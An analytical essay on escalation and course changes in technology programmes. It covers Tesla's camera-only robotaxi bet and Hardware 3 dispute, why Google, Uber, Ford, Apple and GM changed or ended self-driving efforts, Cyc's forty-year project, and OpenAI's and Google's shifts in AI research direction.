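Tesla has probably also kept its camera-only approach because more depends on it than on the technical choices it has reversed. New software reaches millions of cars overnight, and Tesla could buy chips from another company after closing its own supercomputer. Lidar would need new mounts, wiring and calibration, and a software update could not add it to existing cars. Much of Tesla's training data also comes from cars without lidar. Replacing the hand-written code even strengthened the camera bet, because a network that learns from video benefits more from a large fleet.

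Tesla's plan for private cars explains the lack of lidar in its taxis better than cost alone does. Tesla had about 1,300 taxis in December 2026, and fitting each with sensors at the $12,700 estimate would cost around $17 million, a trivial sum for the company. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, said in October that the software in the robotaxis would come to customers' cars. If the taxis depended on lidar, that software would not work in the cars Tesla has already sold.

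Musk's pay may reinforce this. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the $1 trillion package shareholders approved in November 2025 includes targets of 1 million robotaxis in operation and 10 million active FSD subscriptions. Lidar taxis could count towards the first target, but the second depends on selling software for camera-only cars.

Self-justification is harder to support as an explanation. Musk has publicly attacked lidar for more than a decade, and, as in Staw's experiment, he made the original choice and is still in charge. But he also promoted Dojo and then closed it, so pride would explain the difference only if he were much more attached to cameras than to supercomputers. Closing Dojo also cost customers nothing, whereas a reversal on sensors would affect people who had paid for a promised capability.

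### Four million cars with the wrong computer

Between 2019 and 2024, Tesla sold about 4 million cars with its Hardware 3 computer. Owners in the United States could pay up to $15,000 for Full Self-Driving (FSD) software, on the understanding that their cars would eventually drive themselves. WinFuture's *Tesla* (2026) cites an estimate that about 300,000 Hardware 3 owners bought it. Full refunds would cost about $4.5 billion if all of them had paid the highest price, but many paid less.

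In April 2026 Musk conceded that Hardware 3 cannot support unsupervised driving. Tesla had earlier committed to free computer upgrades for FSD buyers. In October shareholders voted on questions for the quarterly earnings call. The question of when Hardware 3 owners would learn whether they could upgrade for free ranked fifth, with support from holders of 652,900 shares. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* that Tesla answered several lower-ranked questions but skipped this one.

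At the shareholder meeting on 3 December, Musk said that the chip itself had a fault, in a part of its design that came from another company. Tesla's earlier explanation, according to 凤凰网's *影响全球约400万辆特斯拉汽车，马斯克承认HW3硬件有缺陷* (2026), was that self-driving needed more computing power than it expected. The fault means the computer can read its memory at only about an eighth of the speed of its successor, AI4, instead of the intended third. Musk did not name the supplier or say when Tesla found out.

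The computer has to fetch the network's weights from memory as it works, so memory speed limits how large the network can be. Tesla rates AI4 at 224 gigabytes a second, and Hardware 3 has an eighth of that, or 28. If the computer read the whole network once for each of 30 images a second, Hardware 3 could run a network of just under 1 gigabyte and AI4 one of about 7.5. Hardware 3 owners therefore get a reduced version of FSD.

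Musk offered these FSD buyers a discount on a new Tesla and the right to transfer the software to it, instead of a new computer. He did not say how large the discount would be or when the offer would start. About 9,500 owners from 42 countries have joined a group organised in the Netherlands that is preparing legal action.

On 16 October 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, threw out orders that let California customers sue Tesla as a group over its claims about self-driving hardware. The judges found too many individual questions about what each buyer had seen before paying, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). They did not rule on whether the claims were false, and the case continues.

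The fault is in the computer, so none of this shows that cameras are inadequate. But the 2016 promise covered all the hardware, and the computer has now failed to meet it for these owners. This gives Tesla a reason not to change the sensors. If it put lidar on new cars, owners of older ones could argue that Tesla had admitted their sensors were not enough. It is a guess that anyone at Tesla reasons this way.

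The Hardware 3 episode also suggests that Tesla's promises do less to keep it on cameras than they seem to. Tesla has backed away from a promise to paying customers, and so far it has offered them only a discount of unknown size. If the Ninth Circuit's ruling stands, breaking the promise about sensors would also cost less, because most buyers would not find it worthwhile to sue alone. Tesla may therefore be keeping cameras mainly because it expects them to work.

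### Miles and hours in late 2026

Tesla's driverless service grew quickly in 2026 from a very low base. In May, Tesla had 42 robotaxis registered in Texas and Waymo had 577, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo’s* (2026). Tesla's total mileage without a driver or monitor passed 380,000 in July and 1 million by 3 September, according to James's *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (2026).

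In the week to 18 October, Tesla logged 438,000 driverless miles in Austin. Waymo's average there was 406,000 a week, and Musk declared that the race "was never a real contest". Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, points out that Waymo's figure is an average for April to June, because Waymo publishes its mileage about three months after each quarter ends. Tesla's figure was for its latest week, when its mileage rose 30 percent. Across all markets, Tesla's best week was 558,000 miles, against Waymo's spring average of 3.9 million. The difference in dates makes Tesla look better in both comparisons.

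On 2 December Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari could not establish whether that total includes miles driven with a monitor on board. It probably does, although a fully driverless total is arithmetically possible. Even if Tesla had matched its weekly record of 558,000 miles in every week from 3 September to mid-October, it would have had only about 4.6 million miles by mid-October. It would then have needed 840,000 miles a week, 50% more than its record, to reach 10 million by 2 December.

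Tesla's service hours are better evidence about its cameras than its mileage is. The Austin service originally ran until midnight, then closed at 10 p.m. On 3 October 2026 Musk extended it to 11 p.m. and said the main remaining problem was pets that are hard to see, "literally trying to avoid grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark". Musk thinks better processing of the camera signal will solve this, and it may, since a modern camera sensor collects more light than a finished picture shows. For now, though, Tesla is limiting its hours because of poor visibility in the dark, the weakness that critics of camera-only driving have always pointed to.

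### What the crash figures can show

By February 2026 Tesla's Austin taxis had been in 14 crashes over an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles, according to Fortune (2026). Tesla's own figure for ordinary drivers is one minor collision every 229,000 miles, and the police record about one crash every 500,000 miles. Comparing the taxis with the police figure is unfair to Tesla, because robotaxi companies must report small bumps that human drivers never mention to the police. EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) estimates that people crash about once every 200,000 miles including such bumps, which still makes the taxis' crash rate 3.5 times that of human drivers.

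With only fourteen crashes, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between one every 34,000 miles and one every 105,000. Even the lower rate is worse than the estimate for human drivers. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to Tesla, because city taxis meet more traffic than the average car and the count includes crashes that other drivers caused. But a trained monitor sat in the car for nearly all of those miles, according to EVXL's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026), and presumably prevented some crashes. The data is therefore little evidence of how safe the newer software is when it drives without a monitor. TechSpot adds that Tesla heavily redacts its reports to NHTSA, so outsiders often cannot tell what happened or whether a better sensor would have helped.

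In July, Elluswamy made a more favourable claim for Tesla, reporting "zero notable incidents" in 380,000 unsupervised miles (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Tesla decides which incidents count as notable. Even if the word meant any crash that police would record, an average human driver would have a 47 percent chance of driving that far without one.

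Waymo has much more data than Tesla. It reports 90 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than average human drivers over 127 million miles, according to an earlier Fortune article (2026). The insurer Swiss Re found 92 percent fewer injury claims. However, Waymo produced the 90 percent figure itself and chooses where its cars drive, and David Zipper of MIT argues that nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is more likely to end in a crash than the same trip with a human driver. Waymo has also reported roughly 50 incidents in Austin, but that count cannot show whether it is safer than Tesla without the number of miles its cars drove there.

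### A result that would settle it

Ten million unsupervised miles would be enough for a first answer on whether Tesla's cars are safer than human drivers. Human drivers would have about 20 police-reported crashes over that distance. A fleet with the same crash rate would have 10 or fewer only about 1 percent of the time, so a count that low would be strong evidence that the cars were safer. Tesla's cars may already have driven most of those miles. The company would need to separate them from the supervised miles, publish unredacted crash reports and let someone outside the company compare the cars' record with that of human drivers on the same streets at the same hours.

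Comparing death rates would take far longer. A fleet would have to drive 300 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate is below the human rate of one per 100 million miles. At October's best pace, Tesla would need more than ten years and Waymo about a year and a half.

An average over all hours would still leave out the disputed conditions. The strongest result for Tesla would be a service that ran all night and in glare and rain, with injury crashes no more frequent than Waymo's in the same cities. The bet would look much worse if Tesla collected ten times as many miles and still had to close at 11 p.m., because Dolgov's flattening curve predicts that outcome. Musk has not said publicly what result would make Tesla add lidar or radar.

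## Why did other self-driving programmes change course or close?

A self-driving programme may change its method, for instance by replacing hand-written driving rules with a large trained network, or its product, for instance by building taxis instead of a highway aid for private drivers. Its owner may also stop funding it. News reports often describe a change of method or product as giving up on self-driving cars. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project in 2009, has changed both its method and its product but has never lost its funding. Uber, Ford, Volkswagen, Apple and General Motors (GM) all stopped funding their own programmes, mostly without evidence that the method could not work.

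### The product Google dropped

To learn how hard the problem was, Google's engineers first aimed to drive 100,000 miles in self-driving mode and complete ten difficult 100-mile routes without human help. They did both in under two years and then looked for a product to sell. Urmson (2016) told the US Senate in *Testimony of Dr. Chris Urmson* that they concentrated on highways from 2011 to 2013. The driver would steer onto the freeway, switch the system on and supervise it until the exit. John Krafcik, who later ran Waymo, called this a quick way to get to market, according to Arab News' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (2017).

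In the fall of 2012 Google lent the cars to employees from outside the team for their commutes. The volunteers signed a promise to pay attention all the time and knew that cameras were filming them. Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) reports that everyone found the commute less tiring, but that one person turned round at 65 miles an hour to search the back seat for a laptop to charge a phone. Others napped or put on makeup. D'Addario (2015) quotes an interview in which Astro Teller, who ran Google's research lab, said that the cars had performed flawlessly but the people had not.

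When a self-driving system relies on a driver to catch its mistakes, improving the system can make the car more dangerous, because the driver pays less attention. Engineers call this the handoff problem. Suppose a system makes a dangerous mistake every 100 miles and an alert driver catches 999 out of 1,000. One mistake gets through every 100,000 miles. Engineers then improve the system so that it makes a mistake only every 10,000 miles, but the driver, after months of watching it work, catches only 80 percent. One mistake now gets through every 50,000 miles, twice as often as before.

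Google's evidence was thin by scientific standards. It has not published how many volunteers took part or how often they looked away, and accounts differ on whether the filmed tests were in 2012 or 2013. Waymo's account also cites a government study in which some drivers took up to 17 seconds to regain control, but that study appeared in 2015, about two years after the decision. Still, the test measured the right thing, because the product's safety depended on the driver and the team had been measuring the car.

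A fatal crash later showed the same weakness in a safety driver paid to watch the road. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, while the driver was streaming a television show on a phone.

Google's test did not rule out selling a highway system responsibly. GM has sold one, Super Cruise, since 2017, with a camera that checks whether the driver is watching the road. By December 2024 customers were driving more than 10 million miles a month with it, according to GM (2024). Google had considered ways to keep drivers engaged, but decided to remove the need for an engaged driver.

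### Who decided, and what it cost

Krafcik, who joined only in 2015, said the company made the decision a couple of days after the napping incident. *Google car project loses leaders*, a 2016 Bloomberg report in the Daily Herald, adds that some of the team wanted to go ahead with a service that was not fully automated, but Google's co-founder Larry Page insisted on replacing the driver completely. The two accounts are compatible if the test gave Page a strong argument for something he already wanted. Teller called the change an "existential" blow to a team that thought it had finished.

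Google's decision to drop its highway system was painful but cost little to carry out, because the company had sold no such systems and had no customers to compensate or factory to convert. Tesla, by contrast, had been selling its driver-assistance software for years before it ran a taxi.

The larger drawback was delay. Waymo did not open a paid public service in Phoenix until 2018, five years after the change, and the public could not ride with nobody at the wheel until 2020. Sebastian Thrun, the project's first head, left in 2014. Anthony Levandowski, one of its original engineers, left in early 2016 to co-found Otto, which worked on self-driving trucks for highways. Urmson, the technical leader, left that August. By then Alphabet's finance chief wanted clearer paths to profit before approving more money. In December 2016 Business Insider's *Here's the biggest thing Google got wrong about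 self-driving cars* described the company as "getting lapped by the competition".

GM's forecast is a rough guide to the income Google gave up. In January 2025 GM expected Super Cruise to bring in about $2 billion a year within five years, according to Fortune (2025). Google made no cars, so it would have had to share such income with a carmaker. Alphabet's revenue was $350 billion in 2024, so it could do without this income.

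### Can driver assistance grow into full autonomy?

Waymo now presents its old decision as a general rule. It called driver assistance a "false summit" in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, published in August 2026. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, had argued in March on the podcast Cheeky Pint that cars needing supervision will never naturally evolve into robotaxis.

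The first part of the argument is that a supervising driver often takes over before a situation becomes dangerous, so engineers never find out what the car would have done. The second is that a highway aid can hand control back when it can't handle a situation, but an empty taxi has to find a safe place to stop without help. Google's 2014 prototype therefore had backup systems for steering, braking and computing, which a car with an attentive driver can do without.

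In the example above, a system that makes a mistake every 10,000 miles would seem nearly perfect to its owner. If each mistake led to a crash, the system would have to become fifty times better to match human drivers, who have one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles.

Companies on the other path expect to close that gap. Sterling Anderson, GM's chief product officer and a former head of Tesla's Autopilot, says that GM will start with highways and add other roads until its cars cover the same area as a robotaxi. "Ultimately, the two converge," he said (Popa, 2026, *GM says its self-driving cars will eventually double as robotaxis*). Lambert reports that Tesla's supporters argue the company will quickly overtake Waymo once its software can drive anywhere.

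Tesla's own taxis are the best evidence against the claim that driver assistance never leads to self-driving. They now carry passengers in Austin without monitors, using software that grew out of Tesla's driver assistance for customers. However, Tesla got there through a gradual launch much like Waymo's, and people still disagree about how much of a head start the supervised miles gave it. Waymo also gains if regulators accept its view, because the standards it proposes favour a company with its long record, as Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) points out.

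### What Waymo changed in its method

Waymo's early software used many specialised models, including one for detecting pedestrians and another for reading traffic lights. Koopman explains that this approach appeals to engineers because they can check each part and write special rules for unusual cases. However, labelling the training data can take thousands of full-time staff. Waymo found that the collection of models became impossible to maintain as it grew, and gradually moved to a few large models trained on far more data. It uses a large "teacher" model to train smaller "student" models that can run on the car's computer.

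Waymo did not fully adopt Tesla's end-to-end approach. Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, told Axios that purely end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety standard at the scale it operates. Fortune (2025) reports that EMMA, an end-to-end system Waymo built for research, was expensive, could handle only a few image frames and did not use lidar or radar. Waymo's cars instead have a separate safety system that checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic law and can block it. A slower model that works with both images and language gives the driving software hints about unusual scenes, such as a police officer directing traffic.

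Waymo kept lidar and radar throughout. It could change parts of its system one at a time while the rest kept working, so it never had to depend entirely on a new method. A separate check on the large model's plans also limits the damage if one is bad. This design costs more than a single network would, and outsiders cannot tell how often the check overrides a plan.

### Four programmes that lost their funding

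| Programme and ending | Money spent | What came before | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's self-driving unit, sold to Aurora, December 2020 | About $1.1 billion on research in 2016–2018, including some other projects | Fatal crash in 2018; collapse in rides during the pandemic | Focus on rides and deliveries, and reach profit sooner |
| Argo AI, closed by Ford and Volkswagen, October 2022 | Ford pledged $1 billion; Volkswagen put in $2.6 billion in cash and assets | Argo could not attract new investors | Ford expected a long wait for profitable self-driving at scale |
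| Apple's car, ended February 2024 | More than $10 billion, according to press reports | Launch delayed to 2028 with a less ambitious system | No public explanation |
| Cruise, defunded by GM, December 2024 | More than $10 billion | Collision and lost permit in October 2023 | Time and money needed to grow; more competition |

Uber's programme had the clearest technical trouble. In March 2018 the New York Times reported that its cars were struggling to average 13 miles between interventions by the safety driver, while Waymo's averaged nearly 5,600 in California. Conditions differed, but not enough to explain that gap. In the Tempe crash, the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her, first as a vehicle and later as a bicycle, and so failed to predict her path. When Uber sold the unit to Aurora, it also invested $400 million in Aurora and ended up with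 about a quarter of its shares, so it could still gain if the technology worked.

Argo was in better technical shape, and Ford lost patience before the method had failed. In May 2022 Argo began running cars with nobody at the wheel in Miami and Austin, but its owners closed it five months later. Jim Farley, Ford's chief executive, said that Ford would not necessarily have to create the technology itself. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion and hired several hundred of Argo's staff to work on driver assistance.

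Apple's case is harder to classify because it never settled on a product. It started in 2014 with plans for a whole car, retreated to software and later returned to the car. In 2016 it reportedly laid off dozens of people from the project (Morris, 2016). A year later, engineers who felt sidelined were leaving for Zoox, a robotaxi startup (Bloomberg, 2017). Shortly before the project ended, Apple was planning a car with highway driver assistance instead of full self-driving. It had not shown that its technology could drive without supervision, but its repeated changes of aim make it hard to blame the engineers alone for the project's failure.

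### Cruise

GM bought the startup Cruise in 2016 for a reported $1 billion. By 2023 Cruise was carrying paying passengers in San Francisco in driverless cars. On 2 October that year a human-driven car hit a woman there and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi ran over her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled towards the kerb. Its software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, after which it was designed to move the car out of the lane.

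Three weeks later California suspended Cruise's permit to run cars without drivers. State officials said the company had not initially shown them footage of the dragging. Cruise then grounded its fleet nationwide. According to the Associated Press' *GM to retreat from robotaxis* (2024), Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 fine for lying about the crash. The software error was probably fixable, but Cruise had also lost the trust of the officials whose permission it needed.

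Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra* reports that GM's robotaxi unit, Cruise, lost its founder Kyle Vogt, nine other executives and a quarter of its staff. GM still said in June 2024 that it would provide another $850 million, enough to last into the first quarter of 2025. Executives kept saying that the taxis would return, so GM's decision to stop funding Cruise came as a surprise, according to *General Motors to stop funding its Cruise robotaxi business* (Mathews, 2024) and a follow-up (Mathews, 2024). The timing is less surprising if the $850 million was a form of staged funding, because GM would have had to decide at about that point whether to provide more. GM found some interest among outside investors but concluded that the future cost was too high. It expected to save more than $1 billion a year by stopping.

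GM kept working on autonomy after closing the taxi business. It merged Cruise's engineers into its own teams and laid off about half of Cruise's remaining staff. In 2025 it announced that the Cadillac Escalade IQ, an expensive electric SUV, would drive itself on highways from 2028 without the driver having to watch the road. In October 2026 it extended the plan to its pickups and other large SUVs without giving a date, according to Claims Journal's *GM Targets 'Eyes-Off' Autonomous Driving for Pickups, SUVs* (2026). CBT News reports that GM's test cars carry lidar.

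This plan brings GM back to the problem that led Google to drop its highway product. An eyes-off car still has to return control to a driver who may have been reading. According to *From 'hands-free' to 'eyes-off'* (St. John and Householder, 2026), GM is studying this in a simulator in Michigan, where it has measured the eye movements, heart stress and sweating of hundreds of volunteers. GM's customers will be allowed to look away from the road, whereas Google's volunteers were supposed to watch it. GM therefore has to design for distracted drivers from the start, which is harder than assuming they will pay attention but more realistic.

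### How long the owners could wait

Alphabet has funded Waymo for 17 years, sharing the cost with outside investors since 2020. Apple funded its self-driving programme for about ten years, GM for nearly nine, and Uber and Ford for between five and six. Wealth alone does not explain these differences, since Apple could have afforded to continue indefinitely.

The owners that stopped had other uses for the money or staff. Uber was trying to survive the pandemic, Ford wanted driver assistance it could sell sooner, and Apple moved some of its car team to generative AI. GM could have paid for Cruise, since it announced $16 billion of share buybacks between November 2023 and June 2024, but it preferred to return the money to shareholders. Alphabet also had expensive plans for AI, but Waymo could raise money from outside investors and by 2024 had a growing service to show them.

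If self-justification keeps programmes going, new leaders should find it easier to stop them than the people who started them. Uber and Argo fit this pattern. Travis Kalanick started Uber's programme and Dara Khosrowshahi sold it. Farley had inherited Argo from an earlier chief executive, and Volkswagen changed its chief executive less than two months before the closure. GM and Apple do not fit, because Mary Barra had championed Cruise and Tim Cook ran Apple throughout its car project. Barra and Cook stopped only after each company had spent more than $10 billion. This is consistent with the original decision-makers being slower to stop, but four cases are too few to rule out differences in money and ambition as the explanation.

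### Which exits look right in late 2026

Driverless taxis work as a service. In August 2026 Waymo was providing more than 500,000 paid rides a week, and it now carries riders in 14 cities. Investors valued it at $126 billion in February, according to CBT News. Nobody outside Alphabet knows whether it makes a profit, because Alphabet does not report Waymo's results separately.

Uber's exit looks right. Its own cars were far behind, and since 2025 its customers in Austin and Atlanta have been able to ride in Waymo's cars through the Uber app. The risk is that Waymo may not always need Uber, because it also has its own app. Ford's exit also looks defensible. Four years after Farley predicted a long wait, only one American company runs driverless taxis on a large scale. It is still unclear whether Ford can buy the technology on good terms. Apple was right to stop and could reasonably have done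 so years earlier, when it could not decide what it was building.

It is less clear whether GM was right to close Cruise. Suppose that rebuilding and expanding it would have cost $16 billion, the amount Waymo raised in February 2026, and that a successful Cruise would have been worth a third as much as Waymo. At Waymo's 2026 valuation, that is $42 billion, so GM needed a 38 percent chance of success to break even (16 / 42). If spending the first $4 billion had shown whether Cruise could win back its permits and riders, a 13 percent chance would have justified spending it, since 0.13 × (42 − 12) ≈ 4. But in late 2024 investors valued Waymo at about $45 billion. A third of that is $15 billion, less than the assumed cost, so continuing would have lost money even if success had been certain.

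GM had a reasonable case for stopping, given what it knew in December 2024, though these sums depend heavily on the assumed cost. Closing Cruise outright is harder to defend, because Uber had shown that an owner could leave and keep a share. A buyer might have offered little after the collision, but GM did find some interest among investors. In August 2025, eight months after ending the programme, GM told employees that it wanted to rehire former Cruise employees.

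## How have AI companies changed their main research direction?

An AI company can drop a research direction more easily than a chipmaker can drop a manufacturing process, because the same computers and many of the same people can start on something else within weeks. OpenAI, Google and Meta have all changed direction since 2020. The main drawbacks were lost independence, broken promises of openness and the departure of well-known scientists. Cyc, a much smaller American project, kept to one method for about forty years.

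### Cyc: forty years of writing down common sense

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, thought that machines failed at ordinary tasks because they lacked common sense. In 1984 he started Cyc, a database meant to supply it. He bet that people would have to write this knowledge down by hand, in formal logic, before a machine could learn much by itself. Once Cyc contained enough knowledge, it would read ordinary text and eventually run its own experiments. According to *Evaluating CYC* (Davis, 2016), the first plan was to encode 400 articles from a desk encyclopedia, along with everything a reader must already know to understand them. Lenat expected the project to take ten years.

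*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) describes how employees write rules for a reasoning program. An employee reads that someone led a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet" and asks how a reader knows whose head it is. The reader knows because horses have heads and barns do not. The employee generalises the fact about horses as far as possible, to "animals have heads", and enters it in logical notation. The program then chains such rules together. It can work out from half a dozen of them, including that people love their children and smile when they are happy, that a mother watching her daughter's first step is probably smiling.

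According to Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), Cyc grew to about 30 million entries and took $200 million and 2,000 person-years to build. That is about $7 and eight minutes of work per entry. Lenat and Marcus report that larger teams generally produced less in total because the work lost coherence.

The first evidence against the bet was that Cyc fell behind schedule. Lenat hoped it would start learning by reading in the mid-1990s, but it did not. In 2005 he told MIT Technology Review that his goal could take another two decades (*Cycorp*, 2005). The magazine's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) announced that Cyc was "finally ready to go to work". By then most AI researchers regarded it as what Davis called "a very elaborate failure", and those who needed a store of everyday knowledge used Wikipedia instead.

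The strongest evidence came from language models, which learned a great deal of common sense from text without hand-written rules. In July 2023, a month before his death, Lenat and his co-author Marcus still described neural networks as a search for a "free lunch". They listed ChatGPT's mistakes, such as saying that Romeo commits suicide at the end of the play and then that there was no way to know whether he dies in it. But they also proposed combining the two methods, so that Cyc could check a language model's answers. Language models have since stopped making most mistakes of that kind without help from Cyc.

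### Why nobody could stop Cyc

Cyc's first backer was the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a consortium that American technology firms set up because they feared Japan's AI programme. For ten years Cyc's managers only had to report to it once or twice a year, according to MIT Technology Review. In 1994 the project became a separate company, Cycorp, whose employees owned all the stock. About half its revenue from 1996 came from US government agencies. The agencies and companies that paid Cycorp mostly wanted tools for searching their databases, so they could judge whether the tools worked without having a view on whether Cyc would ever think.

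Cycorp was profitable and had no debt, so no lender or outside investor could close it. But it relied on paid work to stay independent, and Lenat said that perhaps only half of that work moved Cyc in the direction it needed to go. This is an unusual case for escalation research because the manager who wanted to continue had no outside owners to persuade.

Cyc also had no task at which it could clearly fail. Davis contrasts it with Google Translate, which anyone can test on a few sentences. Nearly everything in Cyc was true, so checking its entries for errors would have revealed little. The important question was how much common sense it lacked, and nobody knows how much there is in total. Outsiders found the system hard to use, so they could not test it without Cycorp's help. Davis, who wanted a fair evaluation, suggested that the company choose its own test. Stanford Magazine had earlier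 noted that many sceptics remained, partly because few people had seen Cyc in action.

Lack of testing also affected the engineering. When Cyc's specialised programs could not answer a question, it fell back on a general reasoning program. Lenat eventually noticed that this program had timed out on more than a million queries in a row, and that this had been going on for decades. The team switched it off in about 2013, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran faster.

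Lenat's decision to start is easy to defend. The profile *Doug Lenat* quotes him saying that few people ever get "a 2-10% chance of dramatically affecting the way the world works" and that those who do should take it. At a cost of $200 million, a 2 percent chance is worth taking if success would be worth more than $10 billion, as a machine with common sense surely would be.

Continuing is harder to defend. Suppose that Cyc began with a 10 percent chance of being a workable method, and that a workable method had an 80 percent chance of learning by reading within the planned ten years. After ten years without that result, the chance that the method works is

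0.1 × 0.2 / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 0.02.

After another ten years it is less than half a percent. Lenat could have disputed the 80 percent, since he thought the database was still too small. But he would then have had to say how large it needed to be, and his estimates kept changing.

### OpenAI leaves games and robots

When OpenAI began in December 2015, much of its work relied on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a score. Its researchers hoped that programs trained this way in games and simulations would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do most of what people can. In April 2019 an OpenAI program beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2, after playing against itself for the equivalent of about 45,000 years. That October OpenAI showed a robot hand that could solve a Rubik's Cube. The hand had trained for the equivalent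 of 13,000 years in simulation and succeeded 20 to 60 percent of the time, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team*.

A smaller group had meanwhile trained networks to predict the next word in a text. Its first GPT model, in 2018, had 117 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion a year later, and GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI published a set of scaling laws, which related a model's error in predicting text to its size, its data and the computing power used to train it. For computing power *C*, the error fell roughly in proportion to

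*C*^−0.05.

Ten times as much computing reduced the error by only about 11 percent (10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89). But the relationship held over a huge range of sizes, so OpenAI could estimate how well a large model would predict text before paying to train it. Intel had no forecast as reliable for its 10-nanometre process. The scaling laws did not predict which new abilities a lower error would bring, and GPT-3 turned out to be able to do many tasks after seeing only a few examples.

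There was no such curve for robotics, because data from robots was scarce. OpenAI stopped the work in October 2020 and moved the team to other projects. The decision became public in July 2021, when Wojciech Zaremba, the co-founder who had led the team, mentioned it on a podcast. "If we were a robotics company," he said, "I think we would continue." But he thought that pretraining, in which a model learns from a large amount of existing data, gave models "100 times cheaper 'IQ points'".

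Zaremba compared robotics with the best other use of the same people and computers, much as Intel's planners had compared memory with microprocessors. He could end the robotics work without saying that the robots had failed. Ending it also suited OpenAI's finances, as VentureBeat points out. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in the company, and GPT-3 was already a product.

OpenAI gave up its lead in robot hands when it shut down its robotics projects in 2021. In June 2024 it was hiring for a new robotics team, according to *OpenAI Revives Robotics Projects Following 2021 Shutdown* (Wodecki, 2024). The Robot Report describes this as a return after a three-year break. The new team was to train models that handle both language and images for other companies' robots, using the same method that OpenAI had left robotics to pursue.

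### From larger models to longer reasoning

By 2024, scaling up pretraining further had become very expensive. Making a $100 million training run 100 times larger would raise its cost to $10 billion and, by the 2020 formula, reduce the error by about a fifth. High-quality text was also running short. In November 2024, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model had improved less on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had on GPT-3. OpenAI released a model from that line as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, called it its largest yet, and withdrew it from its developer API in July.

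OpenAI already had another way to use computing power. Its researchers had trained language models on mathematical word problems since at least 2021, and in September 2024 it released o1, its first model trained specifically to reason. A reasoning model starts with ordinary pretraining, then attempts many problems whose answers a computer can check. It writes out its steps, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The finished model also uses more computing power on each question. On a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, GPT-4o solved 12 percent of the problems and o1 solved 74 percent. OpenAI found that o1 kept improving with more of this training and with more time on each question.

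The move to reasoning models extended the scaling bet more than it revised it. Reasoning models are the same kind of network as earlier language models, they still need pretraining, and they improve with more computing. The move did undermine the narrower belief that pretraining on ever more human text would be enough. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, said in December 2024 that "pre-training as we know it will end". However, if the scaling bet covers any use of more computing, almost no result could count against it. Part of the current dispute over scaling is about what the bet claims.

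The switch was easy partly because OpenAI was already using a backup approach before it needed one. The switch also revived part of the abandoned robotics work. Zaremba said in 2021 that the robotics team had expected to "go very far with self-generated data and reinforcement learning". Reasoning models learn from both, after pretraining gives them a start that the robots lacked.

### Google combines two laboratories

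Google had two AI research groups that worked differently. Google Brain, which began in California in 2011, let its researchers choose many of their own projects and passed useful results to Google's products. In 2017 eight Google researchers, several of them from Brain, invented the transformer, the type of network used in GPT and nearly all later language models. DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, assigned large teams to a few famous problems. Its program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. DeepMind's founders bet mainly on programs that learn by acting in games and simulated worlds, an approach similar to OpenAI's first bet.

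Google had evidence about language models from its own research. DeepMind built one with 280 billion parameters in 2021, and Google Research built one with 540 billion in 2022. DeepMind also corrected OpenAI's scaling advice in 2022 by showing that a model with 70 billion parameters, trained on much more text, beat its own 280-billion-parameter model. VentureBeat had noted in 2021 that DeepMind was moving away from prestige projects towards work with commercial uses, such as predicting the shapes of proteins.

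Google changed course in response to OpenAI's ChatGPT, which was released in November 2022 and gained about 100 million users in two months. Google hurriedly announced a rival, Bard, in February 2023. An advertisement for Bard contained a factual error about a telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in a day. In April Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, merged Google Brain and DeepMind as Google DeepMind under Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder. Jeff Dean, who had led Google's AI research, became chief scientist. The merged laboratory released its first Gemini model that December.

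Brain lost its name and much of its freedom, and DeepMind, which had long tried and failed to gain a more independent legal status, lost its remaining separation from Google. Both also lost some freedom to publish. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that strategically valuable papers on generative AI could wait six months for release. Google had also lost Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, through its earlier caution. He left in 2021 after Google declined to release a chatbot he had helped build, and in 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in a licensing deal that brought him back.

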